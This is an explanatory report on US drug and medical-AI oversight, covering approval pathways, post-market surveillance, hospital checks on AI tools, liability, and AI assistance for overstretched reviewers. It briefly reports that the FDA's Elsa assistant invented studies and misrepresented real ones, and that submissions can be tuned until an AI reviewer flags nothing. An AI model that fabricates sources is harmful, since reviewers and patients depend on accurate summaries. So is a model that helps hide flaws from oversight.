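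The people who make the final decisions keep changing. By April 2026 the drug centre was on its fifth head in 16 months. Marty Makary resigned as commissioner in May, and the White House withdrew its nominee to replace him, Heidi Overton, in November. Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, was due to leave on December 4, according to BioSpace's *Sara Brenner to lead FDA again as Diamantas prepares to step down* (2026). His replacement, Sara Brenner, is also an acting commissioner. The Senate is increasingly unlikely to confirm a permanent commissioner chosen by President Trump, since Democrats take control of it in January, according to CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally*. The agency also has more than 1,000 unfilled jobs after the departures of 2025, according to Bilodeau's *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (2026).

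### Faster routes in 2025 and 2026

The most drastic attempt to speed up approvals was Makary's voucher scheme, which began in June 2025. It promised drugs that served "national priorities" a decision in one to two months instead of the usual 10 to 12. A council of political appointees, including Brenner, oversaw the scheme. Critics said that the FDA didn't explain how it chose the drugs and that senior officials interfered in reviews. By November 2026, the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers, but it had issued no new vouchers since Makary left. Reuters reported that the FDA had quietly shelved the scheme, but the agency denies this (BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*).

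In February 2026 the FDA made a quieter change that may last longer. It stopped routinely expecting two successful large trials for approval, and draft guidance in June said that one good trial with supporting evidence would generally be enough (BioSpace's *HHS debuts ‘unprecedented’ initiative to ‘restore American leadership’ in clinical trials*). The FDA had long made exceptions. Nicholas Downing and colleagues found that 37% of the uses it approved for new drugs between 2005 and 2012 rested on a single pivotal trial.

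Suppose 30 of every 100 drugs entering Phase 3 work. A typical trial has a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works and a 2.5% chance of making a useless drug look better than placebo.

| Per 100 drugs in Phase 3 | One trial needed | Two trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Working drugs that pass | 27 | 24 |
| Useless drugs that pass | About 2 | Almost none |

On these numbers, the new policy gains about three working drugs, lets through about two useless ones, and saves the cost of a second trial. That trade is defensible for a serious disease with no treatment but poor where good drugs already exist. The trade also gets worse if weaker candidates reach Phase 3. If only ten in 100 worked, about a fifth of the drugs that passed a single trial would be useless. A company that uses AI to put many more compounds into trials could cause this, unless the AI also picks better ones. The supporting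 evidence the FDA asks for should therefore be real evidence from outside the trial, not another model's prediction.

The largest plan is SURPASS, a five-year programme to change how trials are run, which the health department's research agency ARPA-H launched on September 30, 2026. The FDA helped to plan it but doesn't run it. Owens (2026), in *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials*, describes three aims: trials without separate phases, analysis of the data as they arrive, and automation of routine work. Computer models called digital twins would help to predict results and reduce the number of patients on placebo. The programme's manager sees no reason not to aim for trials that cost a tenth as much and take half the time. These are still only targets, and teams had until November 30 to submit summaries of their ideas.

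Continuous analysis raises the problem of repeated checks, so SURPASS calls for statistical methods that stay valid however often people look at the data. Such methods exist, but they need stronger evidence at each look, which loses some of the time saved. In a separate FDA pilot, the agency's reviewers see trial data during the trial. If sponsors could see it too, they might change the trial to suit the results, so real-time analysis makes an independent monitoring committee more necessary.

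On October 14 the FDA announced an initiative for rare diseases. It plans to base its evidence requirements on what small groups of patients can realistically provide. The public can comment until December 11, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Feedback On Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026).

### Patients who can't wait

Only 5% of rare diseases have an FDA-approved treatment, according to BioSpace's *FDA's latest rare disease framework seeks to prioritize consistency in flexibility*. Patients with the other 95% have no approved drug, so they gain little from a regulator's caution. Fast approval has sometimes been clearly right. In 2001 the FDA approved imatinib, for chronic myeloid leukaemia, in under three months, based on substitute measures such as blood counts. In a later trial, 89% of newly diagnosed patients who started on it were alive after five years. An extra year of review would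 have led to many deaths, and doctors would have learned little from it.

In 2024 Kesselheim and two colleagues examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval more than five years earlier. Follow-up trials had shown that patients lived longer or better for only 43% of these uses, yet the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval. Some of the unproven uses may still turn out to help, but many patients took toxic and expensive drugs that nobody has shown to help them. Weak approvals also reduce trust in the regulator, as happened with aducanumab, when hospitals and insurers decided to judge the drug for themselves.

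The evidence supports faster approval most clearly when the effect is so large that a small trial can show it, as with imatinib, or when the follow-up trial is fully enrolled before approval. It doesn't support skipping the trial because a model gives a treatment a high chance of working. Cutting the paperwork before a first trial, or the months a completed application waits for a reviewer, is a better way to save time because it removes no evidence.

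People with IPF typically live three to five years after diagnosis, so many who have it now will die before rentosertib's Phase 3 results, expected in October 2029. But approving the drug on its Phase 2a results would mean selling a treatment that may do nothing. American patients who can't join a trial can request an unapproved drug through expanded access, and the FDA allows about 99% of these requests. However, the company must first agree to supply the drug, and no regulator can force it to.

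## What doctors, hospitals and insurers check

FDA approval lets a company sell a drug, but a doctor still has to prescribe it, a hospital may have to stock it and somebody has to pay for it. Any of them can refuse, as some hospitals and Medicare did with aducanumab. When they accept a drug, the records of patients who take it provide most of the evidence about what it does outside trials.

### From the prescription back to the regulator

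| Who decides | What they decide | Evidence that results | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Whether to start or stop the drug | The patient's record, and sometimes a report of harm | Doctors report few of the harms they see |
| Hospital | Whether to stock it, and for whom | Audits of its own patients | One hospital sees few cases |
| Insurer | Whether to pay, and on what conditions | Claims from millions of people, and occasionally a trial | Claims say little about how patients feel |
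| Regulator | Whether to warn, restrict or withdraw | Database studies and trials it orders | Often slow |

If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March 2027, a dermatologist will have to judge whether a particular patient is enough like the people in its trials. By then, the safety record of similar drugs will matter more than software's role in choosing the molecule. Zasocitinib blocks TYK2, one of a family of enzymes called JAKs. Tofacitinib, an arthritis drug that blocks other JAKs, turned out to have serious risks after approval. In a further trial required by the FDA, of 4,362 patients aged 50 or over with a risk factor for heart disease, 4.2% of those on tofacitinib developed cancer, compared with 2.9% of those on an older type of drug. Zasocitinib is much more selective and may not share this risk, but its trials, with nearly 3,000 people, can't rule it out.

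A doctor who suspects that a drug has harmed someone can report it to the FDA, but US law generally doesn't require this. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of drug reactions went unreported. Reports can still reveal a rare and striking injury, such as liver failure in a healthy 30-year-old, but they are poor at revealing an increase in a common problem, such as heart attacks.

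An insurer can pay for a treatment on condition that someone collects evidence about it. In the 1990s surgeons were removing damaged lung tissue from people with severe emphysema, with little proof that it helped. Medicare stopped paying for the operation except in a randomised trial, which enrolled 1,218 patients. In 2001 the trial stopped accepting people with the worst lungs, because 16% of the 69 who had surgery had died within 30 days, compared with none of the 70 who hadn't. The trial later showed that the operation helped some other patients.

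Medicare set a weaker condition for lecanemab in 2023, when it agreed to pay if doctors entered their patients' results in a registry. Everyone in the registry takes the drug, so the registry can show how often side effects occur but not whether the drug slows the disease. Insurers also use AI to decide claims, and the American Medical Association wants regular audits of these tools.

### Rofecoxib

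The FDA approved rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, in May 1999. Merck had designed it to be easier on the stomach than older drugs, and in the company's VIGOR trial of 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis, it was. But 20 patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with four on the older painkiller, naproxen. The trial had no placebo group, so Merck could argue that naproxen had protected people's hearts. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

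The FDA had these results by mid-2000. It had no power to order a change to the drug's label, so it negotiated with Merck, and the new warning did not appear until April 2002.

David Graham, an FDA scientist, worked with researchers at Kaiser Permanente, which both insures and treats its members and so has records of their prescriptions and diagnoses. Their study covered about 1.4 million adults in California who had taken rofecoxib or a related painkiller between 1999 and 2001. Of these, 8,143 had a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease. The researchers matched each of them with about four members of the same age, sex and region who had had neither by the date of that heart attack or death, and compared which drugs the two groups had been taking.

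The odds of a serious heart problem were 1.59 times as high for people on rofecoxib as for people on celecoxib, a similar drug (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.32). Above 25 mg a day, they were 3.58 times as high (1.27 to 10.11). At lower doses they were 1.47 times as high, but the interval just included no effect (0.99 to 2.17). A risk that rises with the dose is more convincing evidence than a single average. But Kaiser's records contained little information on smoking or aspirin use, so the study could not fully rule out other explanations.

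No doctor working alone could have noticed that rofecoxib increased the risk of serious heart problems. About 3.5 in every 1,000 people in the study had such a problem each year, and a doctor with 100 patients on the drug would have seen roughly one extra case every five years.

Graham presented the results in August 2004, and later told the Senate that FDA managers had pressed him to soften his conclusions. Merck withdrew rofecoxib on September 30 because of a different study, its own placebo-controlled trial in 2,586 people with a history of bowel polyps. In that trial, 46 people on the drug and 26 on placebo had heart attacks, strokes or similar problems. In *The Lancet* in 2005, Graham and colleagues estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the US. That is a rough extrapolation, but even a tenth as many cases would be far too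 many for a painkiller.

The Kaiser data ended in December 2001, nearly three years before the withdrawal. A faster analysis might therefore have saved many people, and so might a regulator with the power to require a warning. In 2007 Congress let the FDA order label changes and new studies, and told it to build a system for searching the records of insurers and health providers. The FDA can use that system, Sentinel, to answer some questions in weeks, but someone has to think of them first. Sentinel would also be less useful for rentosertib than for zasocitinib, because IPF is rare and so many patients die within a few years that extra deaths would be hard to spot.

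### A hospital's checks on an AI tool

Hospitals have to do much more of the checking when medical research produces software instead of a drug. In Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?*, Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen points out that most medical AI is never reviewed by a federal regulator. The results can differ greatly between hospitals, depending on their staff, training and resources.

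Many US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. The FDA had not cleared the model, as Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) notes, so each hospital was responsible for checking how well it worked.

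A sensible procedure for a hospital has five steps.

1. Name an owner. One senior person should answer for the tool and have the authority to switch it off. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems* describes an eight-step guide that also starts with executive accountability. A committee can advise the owner, but nobody can ring a committee at three in the morning.
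2. Test the tool locally. The hospital runs it silently on its own patients and decides beforehand what result would be good enough, including for smaller groups of patients.
3. Start on one ward, and record how often staff follow the tool's advice.
4. Monitor it. Each month, someone reviews a sample of records that includes patients the tool did not flag, since a list of alerts can't reveal what the tool missed. Any software update calls for another test.
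5. Write down the rule for switching it off before anyone comes to depend on it, along with how staff will work without it.

If a sepsis tool caught 80% of cases in local testing, a hospital that treats 50 cases a month should expect it to miss about ten of them. If the hospital's rule is to pause the tool after 17 or more misses in a month, a tool that still catches 80% of cases has a 1.4% chance of being paused in any given month, which means a false alarm about once every six years. If the tool began catching only 60% of cases, the rule would have an 84% chance of detecting the drop in the first month. A hospital with five cases a month would need ten months to gather the same evidence.

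In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, issued guidance that recommends much of this. It includes a formal governance structure, local validation, checks for bias, ongoing monitoring and confidential sharing of reports about safety problems. It also recommends telling patients when AI directly affects their care and, where relevant, getting their consent. The guidance is voluntary, but Cohen thinks the Joint Commission may be moving towards making it part of accreditation, which many hospitals rely on to bill Medicare.

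In *JAMA*, Cohen and colleagues called the guidance a good start but warned that many hospitals could not afford to follow it. People at large hospital systems told Cohen that properly vetting a complex new algorithm can cost $300,000 to $500,000. Most US hospitals are small community hospitals, and their patients could miss out on tools that might help them most, possibly including tools trained on their own records.

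The obvious solution is for hospitals to share the work. If 20 hospitals split the cost of a $400,000 evaluation, each would pay $20,000 and then test only how the tool performed with its own patients and staff. Pooling their results would also let small hospitals detect a failing tool much sooner. The Biden administration wanted private "assurance labs" to do the shared evaluation. The Trump administration has signalled that it dislikes this approach, but when Cohen spoke it had not fully explained what it wanted instead.

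### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that uses generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. A generative system can answer almost any question and may answer the same one differently the next day, so nobody can test every case. In August 2026 the agency asked for advice in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper sets no policy and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to carry out its ideas.

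One idea is to rate risk on two axes. The first has four levels of activity: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a professional's supervision and acting alone (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026). The second runs from limited to severe consequences if someone relies on a wrong output. A program that explains a cholesterol result would rate low on both, and one that adjusts insulin doses by itself would rate high on both. The FDA rates AI evidence about drugs in much the same way. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA doesn't say how much evidence each combination would require, or which programs count as devices.

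The FDA is also considering a competency assessment modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first take standard tests of its medical knowledge and safety (benchmarking), then have to show that it works in realistic conditions. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists options for the second stage, ranging from testing on past patients' data, or running the device without letting its output affect care, to a full prospective study. The FDA would assess the finished product, not just the general-purpose model underneath it. Developers of those models could choose to give the agency confidential information about them.

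The comparison with doctors is limited because a newly qualified doctor's mistake affects one patient at a time, whereas a faulty update could cause the same mistake in every hospital that uses the product.

RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments on the paper. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses, supports the two axes but wants clear criteria and worked examples, because companies could otherwise classify similar products differently. It objects to general "competency" and prefers tests of the specific tasks a device will do. This is fair, since a chatbot could pass a broad medical exam and still be bad at deciding who needs an ambulance. But people will ask a chatbot about things outside its intended tasks, so some broad testing seems necessary too.

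Groups representing doctors and hospitals say developers should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices because developers are best placed to evaluate their own products (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a charity for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that oversight should extend to ordinary chatbots, whether or not companies sell them for health purposes.

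The FDA's most consequential question is whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Kellie Owens, an ethicist at New York University, welcomed the attention to monitoring but said vendors don't always keep their products working well. Experience with drugs is also discouraging, since Makena stayed on sale for four years after its follow-up trial failed. The trade would be reasonable only if the FDA could suspend a device quickly and the company had to keep testing it. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) concludes that the overall approach would almost certainly need new legislation.

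### Can a doctor catch the AI's mistakes?

Hospitals and regulators often treat the doctor as the last safeguard. In a survey by the AMA (2026), 81% of US doctors said they used AI in their work, and 88% were concerned about losing skills.

In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases with diagnostic advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. All the doctors had already completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the other half. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 21).

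The trial was small, and a doctor with a real patient can order another test or ask a colleague. A good tool would also be wrong far less than half the time, but doctors might then get used to its being right and become less alert to its mistakes. Experience helps only partly. When Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested radiologists on mammograms in 2023, the most experienced group rated 82% correctly when the AI's suggestion was right but only 46% when it was wrong.

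Doctors who use AI may also get worse at working without it. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* covered four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find polyps during colonoscopy. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

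This was an observational study, so the patients or the workload may have changed too. The centres' results with AI suggest that something besides skill did change. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the original 28.4%, although randomised trials usually find that AI raises detection. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill. The study is a good reason to measure skill loss, but it doesn't show how large the loss is.

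A doctor's review can make results worse. Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and the reviewing doctor catches 60% of those errors but also overrules 5% of the AI's correct answers. The final error rate is 6.75%, higher than the AI's rate without review. If the doctor overruled only 1% of the correct answers, the final rate would be just under 3%.

TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* describes a *JAMA* article which argues that AI alone is likely to outperform both doctors and doctors using AI in the thinking parts of medicine. Two of its authors have an interest in this conclusion, since Neal Khosla runs a health AI company and Vinod Khosla runs a venture capital firm. They may be right about some tasks, but a study of diagnostic accuracy can't show who will notice when an update breaks the software or when a patient's wishes don't match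 the recommendation.

Hospitals could measure how well their doctors catch the AI's errors. They could ask doctors to record an opinion before seeing the AI's advice, plant known errors in training exercises, and keep some sessions free of AI to check whether doctors retain their skills. If doctors miss most of the planted errors, the hospital needs another safeguard, such as an independent test or a hard limit on what the software can do.

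### Who answers for harm

| Party | What an injured patient usually has to show in the US | What makes this hard |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The product was defective or lacked a proper warning | The company holds most of the evidence |
| Hospital | It chose, installed or monitored the tool carelessly, or its staff were negligent | Few settled standards for AI |
| Doctor | The care fell below what a competent doctor would provide | Competent doctors may disagree about trusting the tool |

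Contracts can also shift the cost through indemnification clauses, which may require a hospital to cover the developer's losses if a patient sues. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's October 2026 liability framework targets these clauses and divides responsibility between doctors, developers and health systems. The UK's National Commission likewise recommended contracts that divide duties between makers and providers.

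In the EU, a new product liability directive applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly covers software, and injured people don't have to prove that the maker was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, which deals with one of the biggest obstacles for patients. Lawsuits can also contribute to science. Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the US claims over rofecoxib. Documents from the litigation showed that some of the researchers who wrote the VIGOR article had known of three heart attacks it left out.

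On October 13, 2026, the AMA published a framework for agentic AI that performs clinical tasks. Its central principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence" and kept through good performance. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, sets out the four things a health provider should ask:

1. What clinical task does the AI perform, for which patients and in what setting?
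2. What evidence shows that it can do the task, and what happens if it fails?
3. What may it do, and under whose oversight?
4. Who is accountable for its risks and results?

Providers should keep reviewing the second and third answers as evidence comes in. Accountability should depend on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) stresses that the framework is voluntary. The AMA says the framework will guide its work on liability and licensing.

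On November 9 the AMA's delegates took a position more favourable to doctors. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that they want the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable, instead of the doctor, when a defective product harms a patient. They also want legal protection for doctors who don't use an AI tool or don't follow its advice.

Some evidence suggests that doctors need this protection. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed bleeding in the brain. About 73% held the radiologist liable if an AI had spotted the bleeding, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. Fear of such a verdict could push doctors to follow AI advice they think is wrong. But complete immunity would also protect a doctor who carelessly ignored a correct warning. The Federation of State Medical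 Boards, whose members license and discipline doctors, has argued that doctors should remain accountable for how they use AI.

The AMA's October principle is fairer than a blanket rule for either side. Suppose an update lowers a sepsis tool's sensitivity from 80% to 60%, and a patient dies after the tool raises no alert. The developer should bear most of the responsibility if it released the update without testing it or telling the hospital. The hospital should share responsibility if nobody was monitoring the tool. The doctor should be held responsible for the death only if the patient had signs of sepsis that a competent doctor would have recognised without an alert.

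## Keeping up: reviewer capacity and AI assistance

Grant panels, ethics committees and drug regulators depend on qualified people reading documents. AI has made these documents much faster to write, but reading one carefully still takes hours. A committee that does good work with 40 applications a month may do poor work with 80, even if its rules and members stay the same.

### More documents and fewer readers

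The increase is clearest where applying takes almost no effort. In a notice on fairness and originality, NIH (2025) reported evidence that AI tools had let some lead researchers submit more than 40 different applications in one round. NIH now accepts at most six applications a year from each lead researcher and refuses to consider any that AI has substantially written. The cap affects few applicants, since only 1.3% submitted more than six in 2024, according to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025). The ban on AI writing is harder to enforce because detection software misses some AI-written text and wrongly flags some human writing.

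Per-person caps don't help when more people apply. The European Research Council received 7,710 applications for its 2027 Starting Grants, 60% more than a year earlier, while the planned budget fell from €705 million to €594 million. ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies* reports that about one applicant in 20 would get a grant. The year before, roughly one in 11 did. Some of the increase came from wider eligibility, as the council also opened the grants to people who had just finished a doctorate and to those up to ten years past it. But Mari Moora, a former member of one of the council's evaluation panels, thinks AI is a major factor. She saw many more dull applications that seemed to be largely machine-written, and some cited sources that didn't exist.

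Medical journals have a similar problem. In 2025 Tulsi Suchak and colleagues counted papers that used a large US health survey, NHANES, to link one factor to one disease, a formula that is easy to repeat. They found about four a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in roughly the first ten months of 2024. Trial applications will probably grow more slowly, because a sponsor still needs animal results, a supply of the drug and funding.

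Meanwhile, the FDA centres that review drugs and biologics together lost 18% of their staff in the year to September 2025. FDA's *Net Hiring Data* shows that the drug centre shrank from 6,044 staff to 4,951, and the biologics centre from 1,373 to 1,149. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, said the remaining staff would have to be 20% more productive to do the same work, which would take several years if it was possible at all (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA's drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount*). By the end of September 2026, the drug centre had gained only ten people and the biologics centre had lost another 36, according to BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship*.

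Even so, the FDA has mostly kept to its deadlines. The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* describes an Endpoints News analysis of all 53 new drugs approved in 2025, which found that reviewers met nearly all their target dates. This is reassuring about speed, but the analysis leaves out any drugs still awaiting a decision and can't show whether the reviews were as thorough as before. PharmaVoice reports that overworked staff have had to cover subjects outside their expertise, and that companies sometimes get questions that miss the point. A tired reviewer can meet a deadline and still overlook a safety problem, which may not be discovered for years.

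### Eighty protocols for a committee that can read 40

In an invented example, an ethics committee has 240 hours of reading time a month and spends six hours on each trial protocol, so it can review 40 a month. It begins to receive 80 a month. One protocol in ten has a serious flaw, and reviewers who spend six hours on each protocol catch 80% of those flaws.

| Choice | What happens | What it costs |
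|---|---|---|
| Halve the reading time | Three hours each and no queue | If the catch rate falls to 60%, the committee misses 38 flawed protocols a year; with full reading it would miss 19 |
| Let the queue grow | 480 protocols waiting after a year | A new protocol then waits 12 months |
| Sort by risk | Six hours each for the 20 riskiest, two for the other 60 | If sorting misplaces one risky protocol in 20, one a month gets a third of the reading it needs |
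| Add reviewers | All 80 get six hours | Twice the budget, and a queue while the committee recruits |

The queue is the worst of these for patients, because a good trial waits as long as a bad one. If the committee doubled its capacity after a year, the queue would stop growing, but the 480 already waiting would remain. Even if the committee could review 100 a month, clearing the queue would take two more years.

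Sorting protocols by risk is usually the best first step, and US boards already do a form of this by giving low-risk studies a quick review. The sorting shouldn't rely on the applicant's own rating. Commercial boards can add reviewers more easily because each extra protocol brings a fee, whereas a university board has to persuade its members' departments to release them for more hours. A large increase in protocols could therefore push even more ethics review towards commercial boards, despite any concerns about their conflicts of interest.

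Some research funders use distributed peer review, in which people who apply for a grant must also review other applications in the same round. The number of reviewers therefore grows with the number of applications. UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, plans to use this method more often. One drawback is that the reviewers are competing with the applicants they review. The method would not work for ethics review because it would leave out the lay members.

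### Describing a plan by what it does to people

Drexler relies on human institutions to keep AI research within bounds, but recognises that human attention is scarce. He proposes that AI systems describe research plans in terms of their consequences for people and direct reviewers to the questions that most need human judgement.

The idea suits ethics review. A protocol for a large trial can be more than 100 pages long, much of it about sample handling and statistics. In a description of the kind Drexler has in mind, committee members reviewing rentosertib's Phase 3 trial might read that 320 people with a fatal lung disease will take a pill or a placebo for a year, that eight of the 54 people who took the drug in the earlier trial had abnormal liver function, and that people on placebo may lose lung capacity they won't get back. A lay member can debate those points with a pharmacologist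 on equal terms.

But the description can only be as good as its predictions. For TGN1412, reviewers would have read that volunteers would get one five-hundredth of the dose monkeys had tolerated, which was true but didn't indicate that the drug would harm them. Somebody also has to decide which consequences to include. If the headings are death, injury and cost, a reviewer won't read about twelve extra hospital visits for people who can barely climb stairs. Patients should help choose the headings, for the same reason that they should help choose what a trial measures.

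The second half of the proposal, directing reviewers' attention, is riskier. If the software sends reviewers to three pages out of 100, they are less likely to read the other 97, so they may not notice a problem it missed there. Mistakes by a tool that only adds to what reviewers examine mostly waste their time.

### Elsa and HALO

The FDA has gone further than most regulators in using AI for its own work. In June 2025 it launched Elsa, an assistant based on a large language model, for all its staff. In May 2026 it released Elsa 4.0 and HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 sources of applications and other submitted data. According to the FDA, staff can now query those data through Elsa without uploading documents to each chat. They can also use Elsa to draft documents, analyse numbers, search large files and build their own agents.

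FDA staff use Elsa, for example, to summarise companies' comments on a proposal or compile the history of a drug's submissions over many years (BioPharma Dive's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026)). Tala Fakhouri, the former FDA official who helped write the agency's guidance on AI, doesn't believe it uses Elsa for final decisions. That limit is sensible, but Elsa's summaries can still influence the decisions staff make.

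In July 2025 CNN reported that FDA employees had caught Elsa inventing studies and misrepresenting real ones, and Jeremy Walsh, then the agency's head of AI, acknowledged that this could happen. The agency's main technical response is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software first looks up passages in a defined set of trusted documents and then bases its answer on them. This should reduce the number of invented studies, but the software may still miss relevant passages or leave out important points from those it finds. Reviewers can catch an invented study by trying to look it up, but they have to read the original documents to find an omission.

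The FDA lists other safeguards. Elsa runs in a secure cloud system and doesn't learn from what staff enter or companies submit, and the agency says human experts verify all inputs, analysis and use of the results. Checking everything could use up much of the time Elsa saves. FDA officials told a conference in 2026 that staff used to spend about half their time gathering information, according to the law firm Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*. Cutting that time by a third would let each person do 20% more work, the increase Grossman thought necessary. So Elsa could make up for the lost staff if checking its output took no more than two-thirds as long as gathering the information by hand, but reviewers in a hurry can meet that limit by checking less.

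The officials also reported that AI-assisted redaction, which removes trade secrets before the FDA releases documents, was 98% accurate. That figure is hard to judge without knowing what they counted. If the software finds 98% of confidential passages, it would still leave ten exposed in a file that contains 500.

The FDA doesn't seem to have published any comparison of reviews done with and without Elsa. Fakhouri complains that the agency isn't open enough about how it uses AI, and thinks this would change only if a senior official wanted it to. Walsh and the acting chief information officer had both left by July. In September the agency appointed Jared Seehafer as its first deputy commissioner for technology and AI (BioSpace, *Mikhail, Davis embody the FDA’s stabilization, Seehafer signals AI revolution is coming*), so there is now a senior official who could be asked for more openness.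 Openness has become more urgent since December 2025, when the FDA announced that it was giving staff AI agents for tasks that include premarket reviews.

### AI for committees and funding panels

Ethics committees have far less capacity than the FDA. In early 2025 Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed language models for institutional review boards that would use a board's own rules and past decisions to screen applications for missing items, suggest ethical problems and point out inconsistent decisions. Help with consistency is attractive because 43 boards treated the same study very differently in Lee Green's experiment, but a model trained on a board's past decisions would also reproduce the board's bad habits.

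In a study for the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, Kannan Sridharan and Gowri Sivaramakrishnan tested four general-purpose models on seven research ethics cases. The models covered most of the standard issues, but with a single prompt they did poorly in some cases at identifying risks to participants and judging whether a placebo was acceptable. Further prompts helped. The consent forms the models drafted contained all the basic elements but sometimes left out potential risks. Today's models are much stronger, but a committee should still test whether a model misses risks before using it.

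CRANE, a cybersecurity network that UKRI supports, used AI to reject half the proposals in a funding call before anyone had read them, as Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported in September. Academics were dismayed, and within ten days the network agreed to review every application again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). The call wasn't medical, but medical funders face the same temptation. The head of the Estonian Research Council told ERR News that funders across Europe were discussing options such as having AI rank applications and not sending the bottom third to expert reviewers.

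Moora worries that AI would favour familiar ideas over new ones. In medicine, it could reject a proposal to treat lung fibrosis by blocking a protein that only cancer researchers had studied. The "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain has piloted a more careful approach to screening biomedical proposals, in which an algorithm flags weak ones and people decide whether to remove them.

UKRI now intends to start with a retrospective trial that compares AI's conclusions about old applications with the decisions people made. It is right to test AI before using it, but agreement with past decisions is a poor measure of quality because the reviewers often disagreed with each other. In a 2018 study, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 NIH applications and found essentially no agreement between reviewers of the same application. UKRI would learn more by also sending some of the applications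 the AI rejected to new reviewers, without telling them which ones those were.

The best experiment on AI-assisted review comes from computer science. At ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference, Nitya Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected about 20,000 draft reviews to receive AI feedback, such as a request to make a vague criticism specific. 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews, and assessors who didn't know which version was which found the revised ones more informative. This is good evidence for a tool that comments on a review after a person has read the paper and drafted it, but it doesn't show that reviewers caught more errors.

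An ethics committee needs to know whether using AI changes how many flaws it finds and how long its reviews take. Researchers could run a trial in which they plant flaws in protocols, give the protocols to committees with and without AI, and compare the flaws found and the hours spent. Distinguishing a catch rate of 80% from one of 70% would take about 290 planted flaws in each group, so several dozen committees would have to take part. Nobody seems to have published such a trial.

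### How assistance can go wrong

Applicants and reviewers may use similar AI models. Skadden advises drug companies to run their submissions through AI before filing them, which will remove some real mistakes. But a company that keeps editing until the model flags nothing may remove the wording that drew attention to a problem without fixing the problem itself. If the FDA's model works in much the same way, it won't flag the problem either.

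Models can also be biased towards machine-written work. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported that language models grading summaries scored their own higher than others that people judged equally good. A funder that used such a model to rank proposals would reward applicants who had used a similar model to write them, which is the opposite of what NIH is trying to do.

The usual remedy for one model's mistakes is to add a second model from a different company, but this helps less than it seems to because models often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If two models each miss 10% of serious harms and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1%. If the second model misses half of the harms the first one missed, both will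 miss 5%. A second model is still worth having, but it can't replace a person who reads the protocol.

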